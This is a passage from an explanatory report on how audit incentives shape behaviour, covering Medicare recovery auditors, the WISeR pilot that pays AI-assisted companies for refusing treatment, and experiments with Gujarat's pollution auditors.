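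The auditors' main target was short hospital stays. Medicare pays a fixed sum for most admissions, based on the diagnosis and rarely on the length of the stay, so a patient who leaves after a day or two is very profitable. The hospital could instead keep the patient under observation, a form of outpatient care that can seem much the same to the patient, but Medicare pays two to three times as much for an admission. In 2011 it allowed the auditors to reclaim payments for admissions that had not been medically necessary.

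The auditor's software searches paid claims for likely errors. In 95% of audits of hospital stays, a nurse, medical coder or similar professional then requests and reads the patient's records. In 2011, 57% of these reviews found nothing wrong, 37% found that Medicare had paid too much, and 6% that it had paid too little. Auditors also earn a fee for correcting underpayments, but between 2010 and 2018 they collected $10.07 billion in overpayments from providers and returned $0.71 billion in underpayments to them.

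The average admission cost Medicare about $8,600, so an auditor that reclaimed the whole payment earned roughly $780 to $1,080. The auditor had to pay someone to read each file it reviewed, so a flag cost much more to make than it did for Concentrix. If the review found no error, the auditor earned nothing.

Audits rose more than sixfold between 2010 and 2012. At the peak, auditors examined 4% of all admissions and reclaimed about $1 million a year from the average hospital, or 3% of its Medicare income from admissions.

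### Comparing hospitals across a border

Auditors choose claims that are likely to contain errors, which makes the effect of audits hard to measure. If badly run hospitals get more audits and are also losing patients, audits will seem to reduce admissions even if they have no effect.

Shi avoided this problem by comparing hospitals on either side of the borders between the auditors' regions. In 2011 the firms covering the Northeast and West audited about 3% of admissions at the average hospital, while those covering the Midwest and South audited less than 2%. One Oklahoma hospital had 1.44% of its admissions audited, while its neighbours across the border in Kansas averaged 5.42%. Shi followed 510 hospitals within 100 miles of a border from 2007 to 2015. For each hospital, Shi measured how aggressive the auditor was by how often it audited other hospitals in the same state, so that the hospital's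 own failings would not affect the comparison.

For each extra percentage point of admissions audited in 2011, hospitals admitted 1.9% fewer Medicare patients in 2012. Stays of up to two days fell by 4.6%, while longer stays showed no clear change. Admissions remained lower after auditing was cut back in 2014, although the estimates for 2014 and 2015 are too imprecise to rule out a full rebound.

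The drop took about two years to develop. Shi takes this as a sign that many of the unnecessary admissions were mistakes, because crackdowns on deliberate Medicare fraud have usually cut spending almost at once. Hospitals also had to learn what the auditors would accept. Hospitals that faced more audits were more likely to install or upgrade software that compares a patient's record with the insurer's rules while doctors are deciding whether to admit.

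That learning cost hospitals between $178 and $218 in administration for every $1,000 that Medicare saved. Most of this came in a single jump in 2011, which looks more like spending on software, training and consultants than the continuing cost of answering auditors' letters.

### Comparing patients around midnight

Fewer admissions are an improvement only if the patients did not need them. To test whether they did, Shi used a rule that Medicare introduced in 2013. Auditors could no longer question whether an admission was necessary if the patient's time in hospital, counted from arrival at the emergency department, crossed two midnights. A patient who arrived at 11 p.m. crossed the second midnight after 25 hours, and one who arrived at 1 a.m. did so after 47. The rule therefore made patients who came in after midnight riskier for hospitals to admit, for reasons unrelated to their health.

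Shi used Florida records to compare patients who arrived in the three hours before midnight with those who arrived in the three hours after. Once the rule took effect, the chance of admission for the later arrivals fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to the earlier ones. Hospitals put more of the later arrivals under observation instead of admitting them, and did not send more of them home. Many patients therefore probably received similar care at a lower price.

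Later arrivals were no more likely to return to a hospital within 30 days. On its own, this average proves little, because only about 7 in every 1,000 patients lost an admission. Even if a third of those patients had come back as a result, the overall rate would have risen by about 2 in 1,000, which is less than the margin of error of about 4 in 1,000 in Shi's estimate for returns within 60 days.

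The results for moderately ill patients are more informative because the rule affected them most. Very sick patients are always admitted, and the healthiest almost never are. In the most affected group, the chance of admission fell by a quarter, or 5 percentage points, and returns did not rise measurably. The Florida data do not record later deaths. A separate check of Medicare records found no increase in deaths within 30 days of an emergency visit, but Shi considers those records too unreliable for a firm conclusion.

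### Appeals, a backlog and a settlement

Hospitals thought the auditors were far too aggressive. The Federation of American Hospitals complains in *Medicare Recovery Audit Contractor Program* that a large percentage of the payments the auditors denied were restored on appeal. The official figures for fiscal year 2013 are less damning. Snell's *CMS releases FY2013 RAC report to Congress* reports that providers appealed 30.7% of overpayment findings and that 18.1% of appealed claims were overturned. That implies that about 6% of all findings were overturned, or 9% if the 18.1% applies to appeals at every level, where one claim can count more than once.

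Those rates are much lower than the 32% of all Concentrix decisions that reviewers reversed, but many appeals were still waiting for a decision. Between 2011 and 2013, the number of appeals reaching the third level, an administrative judge, rose by 500%. By mid-2014, 800,000 were waiting at that level. Some hospitals had coordinated their appeals to overwhelm the system, so the number of appeals is poor evidence of how often the auditors were wrong.

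In August 2014 Medicare offered to pay hospitals 68% of the value of their disputed inpatient claims if they dropped all their appeals. Hospitals gave up almost 350,000 appeals in return for about $1.5 billion. The settlement doesn't show how many of the claims were valid, because Medicare paid the same percentage for strong and weak cases.

The delay was less of a risk for auditors than for hospitals. Auditors received their fee once Medicare took the money back, even if an appeal was pending, and faced no penalty for losing appeals often. But they had to return the fee if the hospital eventually won. Part B Insider, a newsletter for medical billing staff, reports that during the pilot auditors could keep the fee if they lost at a later stage of appeal.

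### What each dollar saved

Shi gives a range because of the settlement. The lower estimate assumes that Medicare returned 68% of everything the auditors reclaimed, and the higher one assumes it returned nothing. The figures below show the effect, per hospital, of auditing one more percentage point of admissions in 2011.

| Total by 2015 | 68% returned | Nothing returned |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' fees | $88,000 | $88,000 |
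| Reclaimed money Medicare kept | $232,000 | $721,000 |
| All savings, including deterred admissions | $2.08 million | $2.57 million |
| Savings per dollar of fees | $24 | $29 |
| Share of savings from deterrence | 89% | 72% |

The 68% assumption looks pessimistic because the $1.5 billion settlement was about a sixth of what auditors collected in fiscal years 2011 to 2014. However, hospitals also won some appeals outright.

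Other choices overstate the return. The costs include only the auditors' fees, not what Medicare spent on running the programme and hearing appeals. The savings are the drop in spending on admissions, apparently without subtracting what Medicare then paid for observation care. If every deterred admission had become an observation stay, at a third to a half of the price, the lower estimate would fall from $24 to between $13 and $17. If the missing running costs were also as large as the fees, Medicare would still have saved more than $6 for each dollar spent.

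That was a very good return for Medicare, but the benefit to society was smaller. A hospital probably spends about as much on an observation stay as on a short admission, so where patients only moved from one to the other, most of what Medicare saved was money the hospital lost.

Shi also estimates that the programme saved $9.28 billion between 2011 and 2015. This figure is much less certain, because Shi assumes that hospitals everywhere responded like those near the borders and that savings rose in proportion to the number of audits.

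### New contract terms

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, paused most recovery audits in early 2014 and rewrote the auditors' terms. CMS's *Recovery Audit Program Improvements* (2017) lists the changes, and an earlier CMS document pairs them with the complaints that prompted them.

| | Old terms | New terms | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the auditor is paid | Once Medicare takes the money back | After the second level of appeal | October 2016 |
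| Reversals at the first appeal | No penalty | Must stay below 10% | May 2015 |
| Accuracy | No penalty for a low rate | At least 95% | May 2015 |
| Limit on record requests | Same for all hospitals of similar size | Lower for hospitals with few denied claims | January 2016 |
| How far back auditors can question a short stay | Three years | Six months, if the hospital billed promptly | May 2015 |

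The shorter time limit fixed an unfairness to hospitals, which have a year to bill Medicare. If an auditor rejected an admission two years later, the hospital could no longer bill for the same care as an outpatient visit, so it could lose the whole payment for treatment the patient had needed, even if not as an inpatient.

An auditor that misses the accuracy target may request fewer records, which limits its future income. An independent contractor measures accuracy by checking a sample of the auditor's decisions each month. However, the target for reversals leaves out claims that the auditor denied because documents were missing, the kind of decision that caused many problems at Concentrix. CMS's *Statement of Work* (2025) now requires auditors to contact the hospital at least once more before denying a claim for that reason.

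The 2025 terms also add a bonus for accuracy: each percentage point above 95% raises the fee by 0.2 percentage points. Suppose an auditor with a 15% fee makes 100 findings of $1,000 each, all correct. Its fee rises to 16%, and it earns $16,000. If it adds five wrongful findings that no hospital appeals, its measured accuracy drops to about 95%, and it loses the bonus and earns $15,750, which is $250 less. But if it adds 20 unappealed wrongful findings, it earns $18,000. The bonus therefore discourages only small amounts of padding, and CMS has to rely on cutting record requests to discourage larger amounts.

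Auditors receive an extra 1.5 percentage points for reviewing claims less than six months old, which is more than they receive for perfect accuracy. CMS offers this bonus because it thinks prompt reviews do the most to change how hospitals behave. The terms also reduce the fee when CMS settles with a hospital, and require auditors to get approval for any use of AI.

The programme had already shrunk by the time most of these changes took effect. CMS's *Medicare Fee-for-Service Recovery Audit Program Total Corrections* shows that auditors collected $3.65 billion in fiscal year 2013, $360 million in 2015, $24 million in 2017 and $73 million in 2018. The pause and the two-midnight rule probably explain most of the early fall. The delayed fees and tighter limits may have helped to keep auditing low, but the totals cannot separate their effects. The totals also do not show whether the new terms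 would keep auditors accurate if they worked on the scale of 2013.

### Why it may have worked here

Hospitals were able to defend themselves and appealed nearly a third of the findings against them, while only about 8% of ticketed drivers in Rockland County contested their tickets. Hospitals also deal with Medicare every day, so one rejected claim can change how a hospital handles thousands of later patients, whereas a family that loses its tax credits because of a missed letter can learn little beyond the need to open its mail sooner.

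A reviewer with relevant training read the file before the auditor demanded money, and most reviews ended with no finding. If software had made the final decision, the auditor would have had much less reason to drop doubtful cases.

The contingency fee's contribution is less clear. Auditors on both sides of the border Shi studied earned contingency fees, so the study cannot show whether firms with fixed budgets would have done as well. Shi suggests that the more aggressive firms may have negotiated higher percentages, but the individual rates are not public. As with Concentrix, the fee may have mainly allowed more auditing, since Medicare did not have to pay for it up front.

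Auditors also earned no fee for the admissions that hospitals stopped making, which accounted for at least 72% of the savings. This deterrence reduced their future income, as Polinsky's theory predicts. Shi suggests that Medicare could audit heavily at first and then audit less once hospitals have improved, but an auditor on commission would have little reason to recommend that.

The stakes were also lower than in many of the other cases. Nobody risked prison, and auditors questioned bills only after patients had been treated, so a wrongful flag cost a hospital money. In its AI pilot, however, Medicare pays reviewers to refuse treatment in advance, so a mistake can leave a patient untreated.

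## Medicare's AI reviewers paid from refused treatment

Since 1 January 2026, Medicare's Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot has had a technology company in each of six states use AI to help decide whether Medicare will cover certain treatments. A company that refuses a treatment can earn up to a quarter of what Medicare usually pays for it. In the first six months, use of these treatments fell by about 15–20% relative to other states. But neither Medicare nor the companies seem to have published how many refusals were reversed after doctors challenged them, so it is unclear whether the pilot cut waste, necessary care, or both.

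### How a company reviews a request

Private insurers often require prior authorization, meaning a doctor must get approval before treating the patient. Traditional Medicare, the part of the programme the government runs itself, had required this only for a short list of services, such as repeated ambulance rides. For most other treatments, any review happened when the bill arrived or later.

CMS argues that paying doctors for each treatment leads them to provide too many. For WISeR's first year, it chose 13 services it considers prone to fraud and waste, including steroid injections into the spine, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some regions, skin substitutes for wounds that will not heal. CMS was also concerned about patients' health, and its notice in the Federal Register (2025) cites research on how patients fare when treated by providers who commit fraud.

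TechTarget's *Meet the 6 vendors participating in the CMS WISeR Model* lists the companies and the state each one covers: Genzeon in New Jersey, Innovaccer in Ohio, Virtix Health in Washington, Zyter in Arizona, Cohere Health in Texas and Humata Health in Oklahoma.

A doctor who asks for approval before treatment should get an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. One company's software, Innovaccer's, searches the patient's records for the information that Medicare's rules require. A company must have a clinician confirm that a request fails those rules before refusing it, but CMS does not require this step for approvals. Bair, a doctor at Wills Eye Hospital, therefore prefers to call the process AI-assisted in *AI-Assisted Prior Authorization in Traditional Medicare* (2026).

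Doctors can also treat the patient without asking. Medicare then holds the bill while the company requests the records, and denies it if the records do not arrive within 45 days.

A doctor who disagrees with a refusal can resubmit the request any number of times, and can ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company who knows the specialty. A formal appeal is harder because Medicare's appeals system deals with denied bills, and there is no bill until the patient has been treated. The doctor must therefore treat the patient, submit a bill that Medicare will deny, and then appeal. A doctor who will not risk going unpaid for an expensive implant can only go back to the company that refused, which loses its fee if it reverses the refusal. Concentrix had the same conflict of interest until HMRC took over its reviews.

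### What a refusal pays

CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), in the version dated 1 May, sets the fee for each refusal:

fee = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier.

The benchmark is the average that Medicare paid in the state over the previous 12 months, at current prices, for the treatment and most other items billed with it for the same day. It excludes the patient's share of the cost. The discount is the proportion of bills for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025, since Medicare was already making those savings. The quality multiplier depends on a score for the company's accuracy and promptness.

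Suppose the benchmark is $2,000 and the discount is 10%. The discount leaves $1,800, and a quarter of that is $450.

| Quality score | Multiplier | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| 85–100% | 100% | $450.00 |
| 60–84% | 95% | $427.50 |
| Below 60% | 90% | $405.00 |

A company with the worst score loses only $45 per refusal. If it made 100 refusals at the full fee, it could recover the loss by making 12 more.

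Some press reports give the companies a smaller share. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* puts it at "as much as 20%" of the savings, and other reports give 10–20%. The rate in the guide is 25%, but the discount and a poor quality score can lower the fee to about 20% of the benchmark, as in this example. CMS also changed the payment method in December 2025, so some reports may describe older terms.

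The fee does not depend on what happens to the patient next. If someone who is refused a spinal injection has physical therapy or an operation instead, Medicare pays for that, but the company's fee stays the same. Shi's estimate of what the recovery auditors saved seems to leave out similar costs.

### When a wrongful refusal pays

The formula for the value of a wrongful flag needs one change here. A WISeR company has to answer every request, so the formula should compare what the company earns by refusing with what it earns by approving, which is nothing.

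Suppose each refusal takes $50 more of a clinician's time than an approval, and each resubmission costs another $50 to review. The company wrongly refuses 100 requests and earns a $450 fee for each refusal that stands. Sixty of the doctors resubmit and win approval, and the other 40 give up. The company collects $18,000 in fees and spends $8,000 on the extra reviews, so it ends up $10,000 better off than if it had approved all 100. Doctors would have to get 80 of the 100 refusals reversed before the company stopped gaining from them.

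CMS defends the payment terms in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A company receives only one payment per patient for a given service, however often the doctor resubmits, and it bears the cost of every repeat review. CMS argues that this rewards companies for deciding correctly the first time. The example supports CMS to some extent, since the company loses money if enough doctors resubmit. But the pilot also uses AI to make reviews cheaper, which weakens this safeguard. If each extra review cost $10 instead of $50, doctors would have to get about 96% of wrongful refusals overturned to make them unprofitable.

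The quality multiplier adds little. At the worst score, and with reviews at $50, the break-even point falls from 80% to 78%.

CMS has a better check and stronger sanctions than HMRC had. It audits the companies' decisions against Medicare's coverage rules, while HMRC tested each month whether Concentrix had followed procedure. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the programme, which is due to run until the end of 2031. Losing six years of business would matter far more than a 10% cut in fees, so frequent, strict audits could make careless refusals unprofitable. The public cannot yet judge how strict the audits are. In June 2026, DelBene, Bera and colleagues (2026), a group of House members, asked CMS when it would release the first audit.

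The rules also leave gaps. A company loses its fee if the doctor resubmits within 120 days of the first decision and wins approval. After that, Medicare treats the request as new for payment purposes, so an approval no longer cancels the original fee. Under the guide, the company could apparently earn a second fee by refusing the new request, which is hard to reconcile with CMS's promise of one payment per patient. The 120 days run from the decision, so if the letter arrives three weeks late, the doctor has three weeks less to resubmit. If a different doctor gets the treatment approved for the patient, that request does not count as a resubmission, so the company seems to keep the first fee.

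Companies may also refuse a request because of technical errors or missing documents. The guide does not exclude those refusals from payment, although CMS's summary describes the fee as payment for refusing requests that fail Medicare's coverage criteria. If companies are paid for these refusals, they have less reason to ask the doctor's office for missing documents.

Starting in July 2026, doctors are exempt from the reviews for a year or more if they make at least 10 requests in an assessment period and have at least 90% approved. A company can lower the 90% threshold but cannot raise it. It earns nothing on an exempt doctor's patients, but it also saves the cost of reviewing the doctor's requests.

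Suppose a doctor makes 100 requests a year and the company permanently refuses 10 of them. At $50 a review, the company spends $5,000 to earn $4,500, so it would rather exempt the doctor. At $10 a review, it makes a $3,500 profit and would rather keep the doctor in the system. The company also decides which requests to approve, so it has some control over which doctors reach a 90% approval rate.

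### Refusals and delays in the first months

Most of what the public knows about the pilot's early months comes from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that sued CMS for its records in March 2026. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) summarises the roughly 1,000 pages the group released in September. The group published more than 800 further pages in October (EFF, 2026).

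Two companies together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, according to the September records. One of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. On its own, a high refusal rate could mean that doctors in Washington were ordering many treatments that patients did not need, that they did not yet know what paperwork to send, or that Virtix was too strict.

Innovaccer was later much more lenient. In slides for Ohio doctors, Innovaccer & Ohio State Medical Association (2026) report 45,000 cases since May. The company dismissed about 22% of them without a medical review, usually because the service or the doctor was outside the pilot, and it earns no fee for a dismissal. It was waiting for records in about 15% of cases, and it approved about 80%, presumably of those it decided. If so, it refused between 5,000 and 6,000 requests.

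Patients often waited far longer than three days for an answer, and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio told CMS in March that patients were calling their offices in tears from pain. One office had waited more than a month and a half for a tracking number. Medicare's claims system generates those numbers, so that delay may not have been entirely Innovaccer's fault.

Between February and March, CMS wrote to four of the six companies. Hanson describes the letters and the companies' replies in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

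| Company | Date of letter | CMS's complaint | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genzeon | 6 February | 459 cases awaiting a decision letter, some for 23 days | Took responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes |
| Innovaccer | 20 February | Online portal not working by an extended deadline | None released |
| Zyter | 27 February | No decision letters sent to doctors or patients | Blamed technical problems and a late start, and said it was now meeting deadlines |
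| Virtix | 17 March | Blank or incomplete letters, and questionable patterns of refusals | None released |

Only the letter to Virtix questioned the refusals themselves. Even in that case, CMS's later corrective action concerned timeliness, not the accuracy of the company's AI, according to the law firm Parker Poe (2026). But a blank refusal letter helps protect the company's fee, whether or not anyone intended that, because the doctor cannot tell what to fix.

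Hanson notes that the letters do not show that patients went without treatment they needed. The best public evidence of harm comes from an April survey of 16 hospitals by Washington state's hospital association. Approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that had previously been completed in about two. Hospitals also hired staff to handle the paperwork.

### Why fewer procedures may not mean less waste

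Neprash and Barnett, of the University of Minnesota and Brown University, published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six states with others over the first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) gives the main figures in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*.

| Service | Change in pilot states | Change in other states |
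|---|---|---|
| Spinal steroid injections | −7% | +14% |
| Other services under review | −22% | −4% |
| Services planned for the pilot but left out | −2% | +5% |

Levin-Scherz puts the fall relative to other states at about 15% for the injections and 20% for the other services under review. The study found no significant change in services that weren't under review. Those should have fallen too if doctors in the pilot states had been doing less of everything, so the pilot probably caused most of the fall.

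The WISeR pilot may not have caused the whole 15–20% fall. Services it left out also did 7 percentage points worse in the pilot states than elsewhere. That could easily be chance, but if it reflects a real difference between the states, the pilot's own effect was smaller. On the other hand, the records include patients outside traditional Medicare, whom WISeR doesn't cover. If their treatment didn't change, the fall among covered patients must have been steeper.

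Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports an immediate drop in use, which faded between the first and second quarters. Some of the drop may have come from delays in approval. A patient who needed an injection in February and got approval in April would lower the first quarter's figures and raise the second's. Use may also have risen because doctors learned what the companies wanted to see in the records, or because Medicare's contractors fixed some of the early technical faults.

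Even a lasting fall would not show that the refusals were right. When CMS invited companies to apply, it cited an estimate that waste accounts for about 25% of US health spending. Suppose a quarter of requests for the services under review are for treatment the patient does not need. Two companies each receive 1,000 requests and refuse 200. One reads the records carefully, and the other refuses every fifth request without looking.

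| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Unneeded treatments refused | 180 | 50 |
| Needed treatments refused | 20 | 150 |
| Wrongful share of refusals | 10% | 75% |
| Fall in use | 20% | 20% |
| Fees, if every refusal stands | $90,000 | $90,000 |

A study that counts procedures would show the same fall in use for both companies. The careless company would probably lose more of its fees, because doctors should find it easier to overturn a refusal when the patient clearly needs the treatment. But it would also spend less on reading records.

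Some doctors may stop requesting treatments they know they cannot justify, which is what CMS wants. Others may stop offering a useful injection because the paperwork takes too long. Both decisions reduce the use of treatment without producing a refusal that anyone could review.

The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* acknowledges that the study cannot determine whether patients needed the care they went without. Shi learned more about the recovery auditors' effects by checking whether patients denied an admission came back to hospital. A similar study of WISeR would have to follow patients for longer and measure different outcomes. Someone refused a spinal injection is unlikely to die as a result, but may spend months in pain, take more painkillers or end up having an operation.

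Spending figures will be even harder to interpret. *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare's New WISeR Model*, from the health policy research group KFF, found that skin substitutes account for the vast majority of spending on the services under review, and that rising prices drove much of the growth. CMS introduced new nationwide payment rates for skin substitutes at the same time as the pilot, so Medicare could spend far less on these services in 2026 even if the companies approved every request.

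### Pay and the rushed launch

CMS launched the pilot six months after announcing it, despite warnings from doctors and one of the companies that there was too little time to prepare. About a month before the start, Innovaccer told CMS that its software lacked some functions and that it had not fully tested the rest. The company planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready. According to EFF, Innovaccer was still developing or testing some features in April.

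Innovaccer's plan for automatic approvals, which earn nothing, suggests that the fee did not drive everything the companies did. The delays are also weak evidence of a profit motive, because a company collects no fee on undecided requests and slow answers lower its quality score. Concentrix's backlog cost it money in much the same way.

The fee may also have contributed to the delays indirectly, by leaving companies short of money for staff. Suppose a company refuses 20 of every 100 requests and then approves half of those when they are resubmitted. At $450 each, the other 10 refusals bring in $4,500, or $45 per request received. That has to pay for the software, clinicians, repeat reviews and phone line. If doctors improve and the company refuses only 10 in 100, the same calculation gives $22.50 per request. Innovaccer says that its workload is well above what it projected, and that it receives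 80 to 100 calls, voicemails and emails each weekday, mostly about the status of a request.

Fees are more likely to affect how many requests companies refuse, but the pay terms alone cannot explain why refusal rates differ between Virtix and Innovaccer. Both earn fees under the same formula, yet Virtix refused more than half of the requests it decided in the first quarter, and Innovaccer later refused about a fifth. The companies cover different states, and their figures come from different months, when doctors had different amounts of practice with the system. The fee could still have pushed both refusal rates up.

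Use could also have fallen without a refusal fee. According to *Evaluation of Prior Authorization in Medicare Nonemergent Ambulance Transport*, earlier studies usually found that prior authorization reduced spending on the services it covered, though the effect sometimes faded. The regional contractors that normally process Medicare's claims are paid the cost of their reviews and get no share of what they refuse. Having them review the same 13 services in a few comparable states would show much more clearly what the fee adds.

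Reversal rates for each company would be the most useful evidence available now. CMS must already have much of the data needed to calculate them, because it can't pay the companies in full until it knows which refusals doctors overturned. The period for resubmitting requests refused between January and March closed on 28 July 2026, and the one for April to June closed on 27 October. CMS would also need to check a random sample of the refusals that nobody challenged.

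### The fight over the pilot

Tahir (2026) reports in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* that doctors and patients have called the trial "horrendous". Yaver (2026) argues in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* that instead of reducing waste, the trial puts administrative barriers in front of the patients who most need care. EFF questions whether a clinician's review offers much protection, since research has found that AI recommendations often influence the people who are supposed to check them. A clinician who works for a company that earns money from refusals may find it even harder to disagree with the software, although nobody has published a test of this for WISeR.

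Medicare's supporters can reply that doctors have a financial interest too, since a clinic that earns a fee for each injection is not a neutral judge of whether the patient needs it. But giving the reviewer the opposite interest does not make the decision neutral. The decision may just go to whoever persists longer, which favors a company with software over a patient in pain.

In a June 2025 planning document, CMS considered adding services that need more urgent decisions, including cancer treatment, MRI scans and air ambulances. Refusing one of these services could do serious harm even if a doctor overturned the refusal six weeks later, but the company would only lose its fee and pay for another review.

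The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal agencies for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that CMS should have submitted the document launching the WISeR pilot to Congress for review before it took effect. It found that the document in effect transferred authority over some Medicare payments to the companies. In June, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee approved a spending bill that would have barred federal money for the pilot (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*).

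The Senate was less receptive. Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* that on 16 July it voted 46–50, along party lines, against taking up Democrat Ron Wyden's resolution to repeal the pilot. The House spending bill then stalled, and Congress passed a temporary funding law that left the pilot running.

That law expires on 11 December 2026. By 3 December, Senate leaders were preparing to combine another temporary funding measure with defence and other legislation, according to *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military* (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026). Opponents of WISeR could try to add a ban to that package or wait until 3 January, when Democrats take control of both chambers. A House Democratic task force on healthcare costs has already recommended ending the pilot.

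## Regulators and auditors paid by those they check

Medicare's AI reviewers earn money by refusing treatment, so critics expect them to refuse too much. An overseer paid by the party it checks is instead more likely to miss violations. In the Indian state of Gujarat, auditors working for the factories they inspected often reported illegal pollution as legal. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which auditors became much more truthful once factories no longer chose or paid them.

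Whether taking money from the regulated creates this problem depends largely on whether the payer can take its money elsewhere. A client fee goes to an overseer that the payer chose and can replace, whereas everyone under a regulator must pay a levy, whatever the regulator finds. If a city charges every restaurant $500 a year for inspections, the city loses no money by giving a bad report. If each restaurant can spend the $500 on an inspector of its choice, a strict inspector will soon have fewer customers than a lenient one.

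Credit ratings seem to follow this pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite Strobl and Xia, who compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one charging the companies and the other charging investors. The agencies' ratings differed more where the one that charged companies seemed to have more business at stake.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the Gujarat High Court ordered certain highly polluting plants to send the state's pollution regulator an audit every year. Each plant hires and pays an audit firm, which is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and water. Under safeguards set by the court, the regulator recertifies audit teams every two years and can strike off auditors that file false reports. The safeguards also limit each team to 15 plants a year and bar a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

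Audit prices suggested that these safeguards were failing. Plants reported paying about $480 on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800, so many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

Suppose an auditor makes $300 a year from each of 15 plants. If it reports a violation at one of them, that plant hires someone else for the next two years, and the auditor loses $600. If the regulator catches it hiding the violation and withdraws its certificate for two years, the auditor loses $9,000. An auditor that cares only about money will therefore hide the violation unless it thinks the chance of losing its certificate is more than about 7%. In practice, the regulator thought the audits were useless and barely reviewed them, so the chance was probably much lower.

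The experiment covered 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. In 2009 and 2010, 240 of them went on hiring their own auditors. The other 233, chosen at random, came under new rules:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of $900, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
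- Engineering colleges back-checked 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically 10 days after the audit, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the bottom quarter $700.

Unlike nearly every other scheme in the earlier cases, the accuracy pay let an auditor earn the top rate without finding any violations. The pool's money came from the study's funds, so the experiment did not test a levy. A regulator copying the scheme could fill the pool by charging every plant.

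### What the auditors and the plants did

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some of the plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of the legal maximum. Particulates are fine particles in the smoke.

| | Plant hired its auditor | Researchers assigned the auditor |
|---|---|---|
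| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |
| Excess share of readings reported as legal, all pollutants | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

When plants hired their own auditors, the auditors reported only 7% of particulate readings above the limit, while back-checks found 59%. The auditors seem to have preferred readings that were within the limit but not suspiciously low.

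Assigned auditors still understated pollution slightly on average. The new rules therefore don't seem to have led them to invent violations, although some individual flags could have been wrong.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at an assigned plant than at a plant that had hired it. This largely rules out the explanation that the new scheme attracted more honest firms.

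About six months after the last audits, plants under the new rules also polluted less than the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution showed no clear change. The estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14, though Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

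The share of readings within the legal limit barely moved, because the worst polluters made nearly all the cuts. More accurate flags changed behaviour only where plants expected someone to act on them, and the worst polluters were the most likely to be punished if reported honestly. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where they found less than one and a half times the limit.

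Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300. The benefit estimate depends on strong assumptions about the damage pollution does. The cost estimate includes what plants spent on pollution control equipment but not on running it.

### Why no single part gets the credit

Every plant under the new rules got all four changes, so the experiment can't show how much any one of them contributed. Testing every combination would have meant splitting the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for reliable estimates.

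Some of the parts also depend on one another. If a central pool pays the fee but plants still choose their auditors, auditors can still win work by being known as lenient. If the regulator assigns auditors but lets the fee fall to $480, the auditors can't afford to take the measurements. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can keep the extra money and go on inventing readings.

The best evidence on a single part concerns the accuracy pay. Reported pollution at assigned plants had been falling through the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect. But feedback or a different mix of auditors could explain some of the jump, because the researchers had also used the auditors' first-year readings to show each of them how the scoring worked, and they reassigned auditors at the start of the second year.

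Back-checks may have had an effect of their own. Auditors reported more accurately at plants that hired them if they had recently had a back-check at such a plant, presumably because they now thought it could happen again. Duflo and colleagues doubt that back-checks would achieve much while plants still chose their auditors. In the earlier example, though, a 20% chance of a back-check would make honest reporting worthwhile if half the auditors it exposed lost their certificates. The experiment specified no such penalty in its first year, so it provides little evidence about back-checks with serious consequences.

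### Banks that can change supervisor

In American bank supervision, a levy can work like a client fee because banks can switch supervisors. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) charges the national banks it supervises. An American Banker opinion piece, *Regardless of who leads it, OCC has inherent conflict of interest*, puts these fees at more than 95% of the agency's $1.1 billion annual revenue. Every national bank has to pay them, but a bank that finds the OCC too strict can apply for a state charter and pay a state supervisor instead. Henderson and Tung (2012), in *Reverse Regulatory Arbitrage*, describe banks' freedom to pick their regulators before the financial crisis as "a race to the bottom". They propose an auction in which examiners choose which banks to supervise and earn more if those banks avoid failure.

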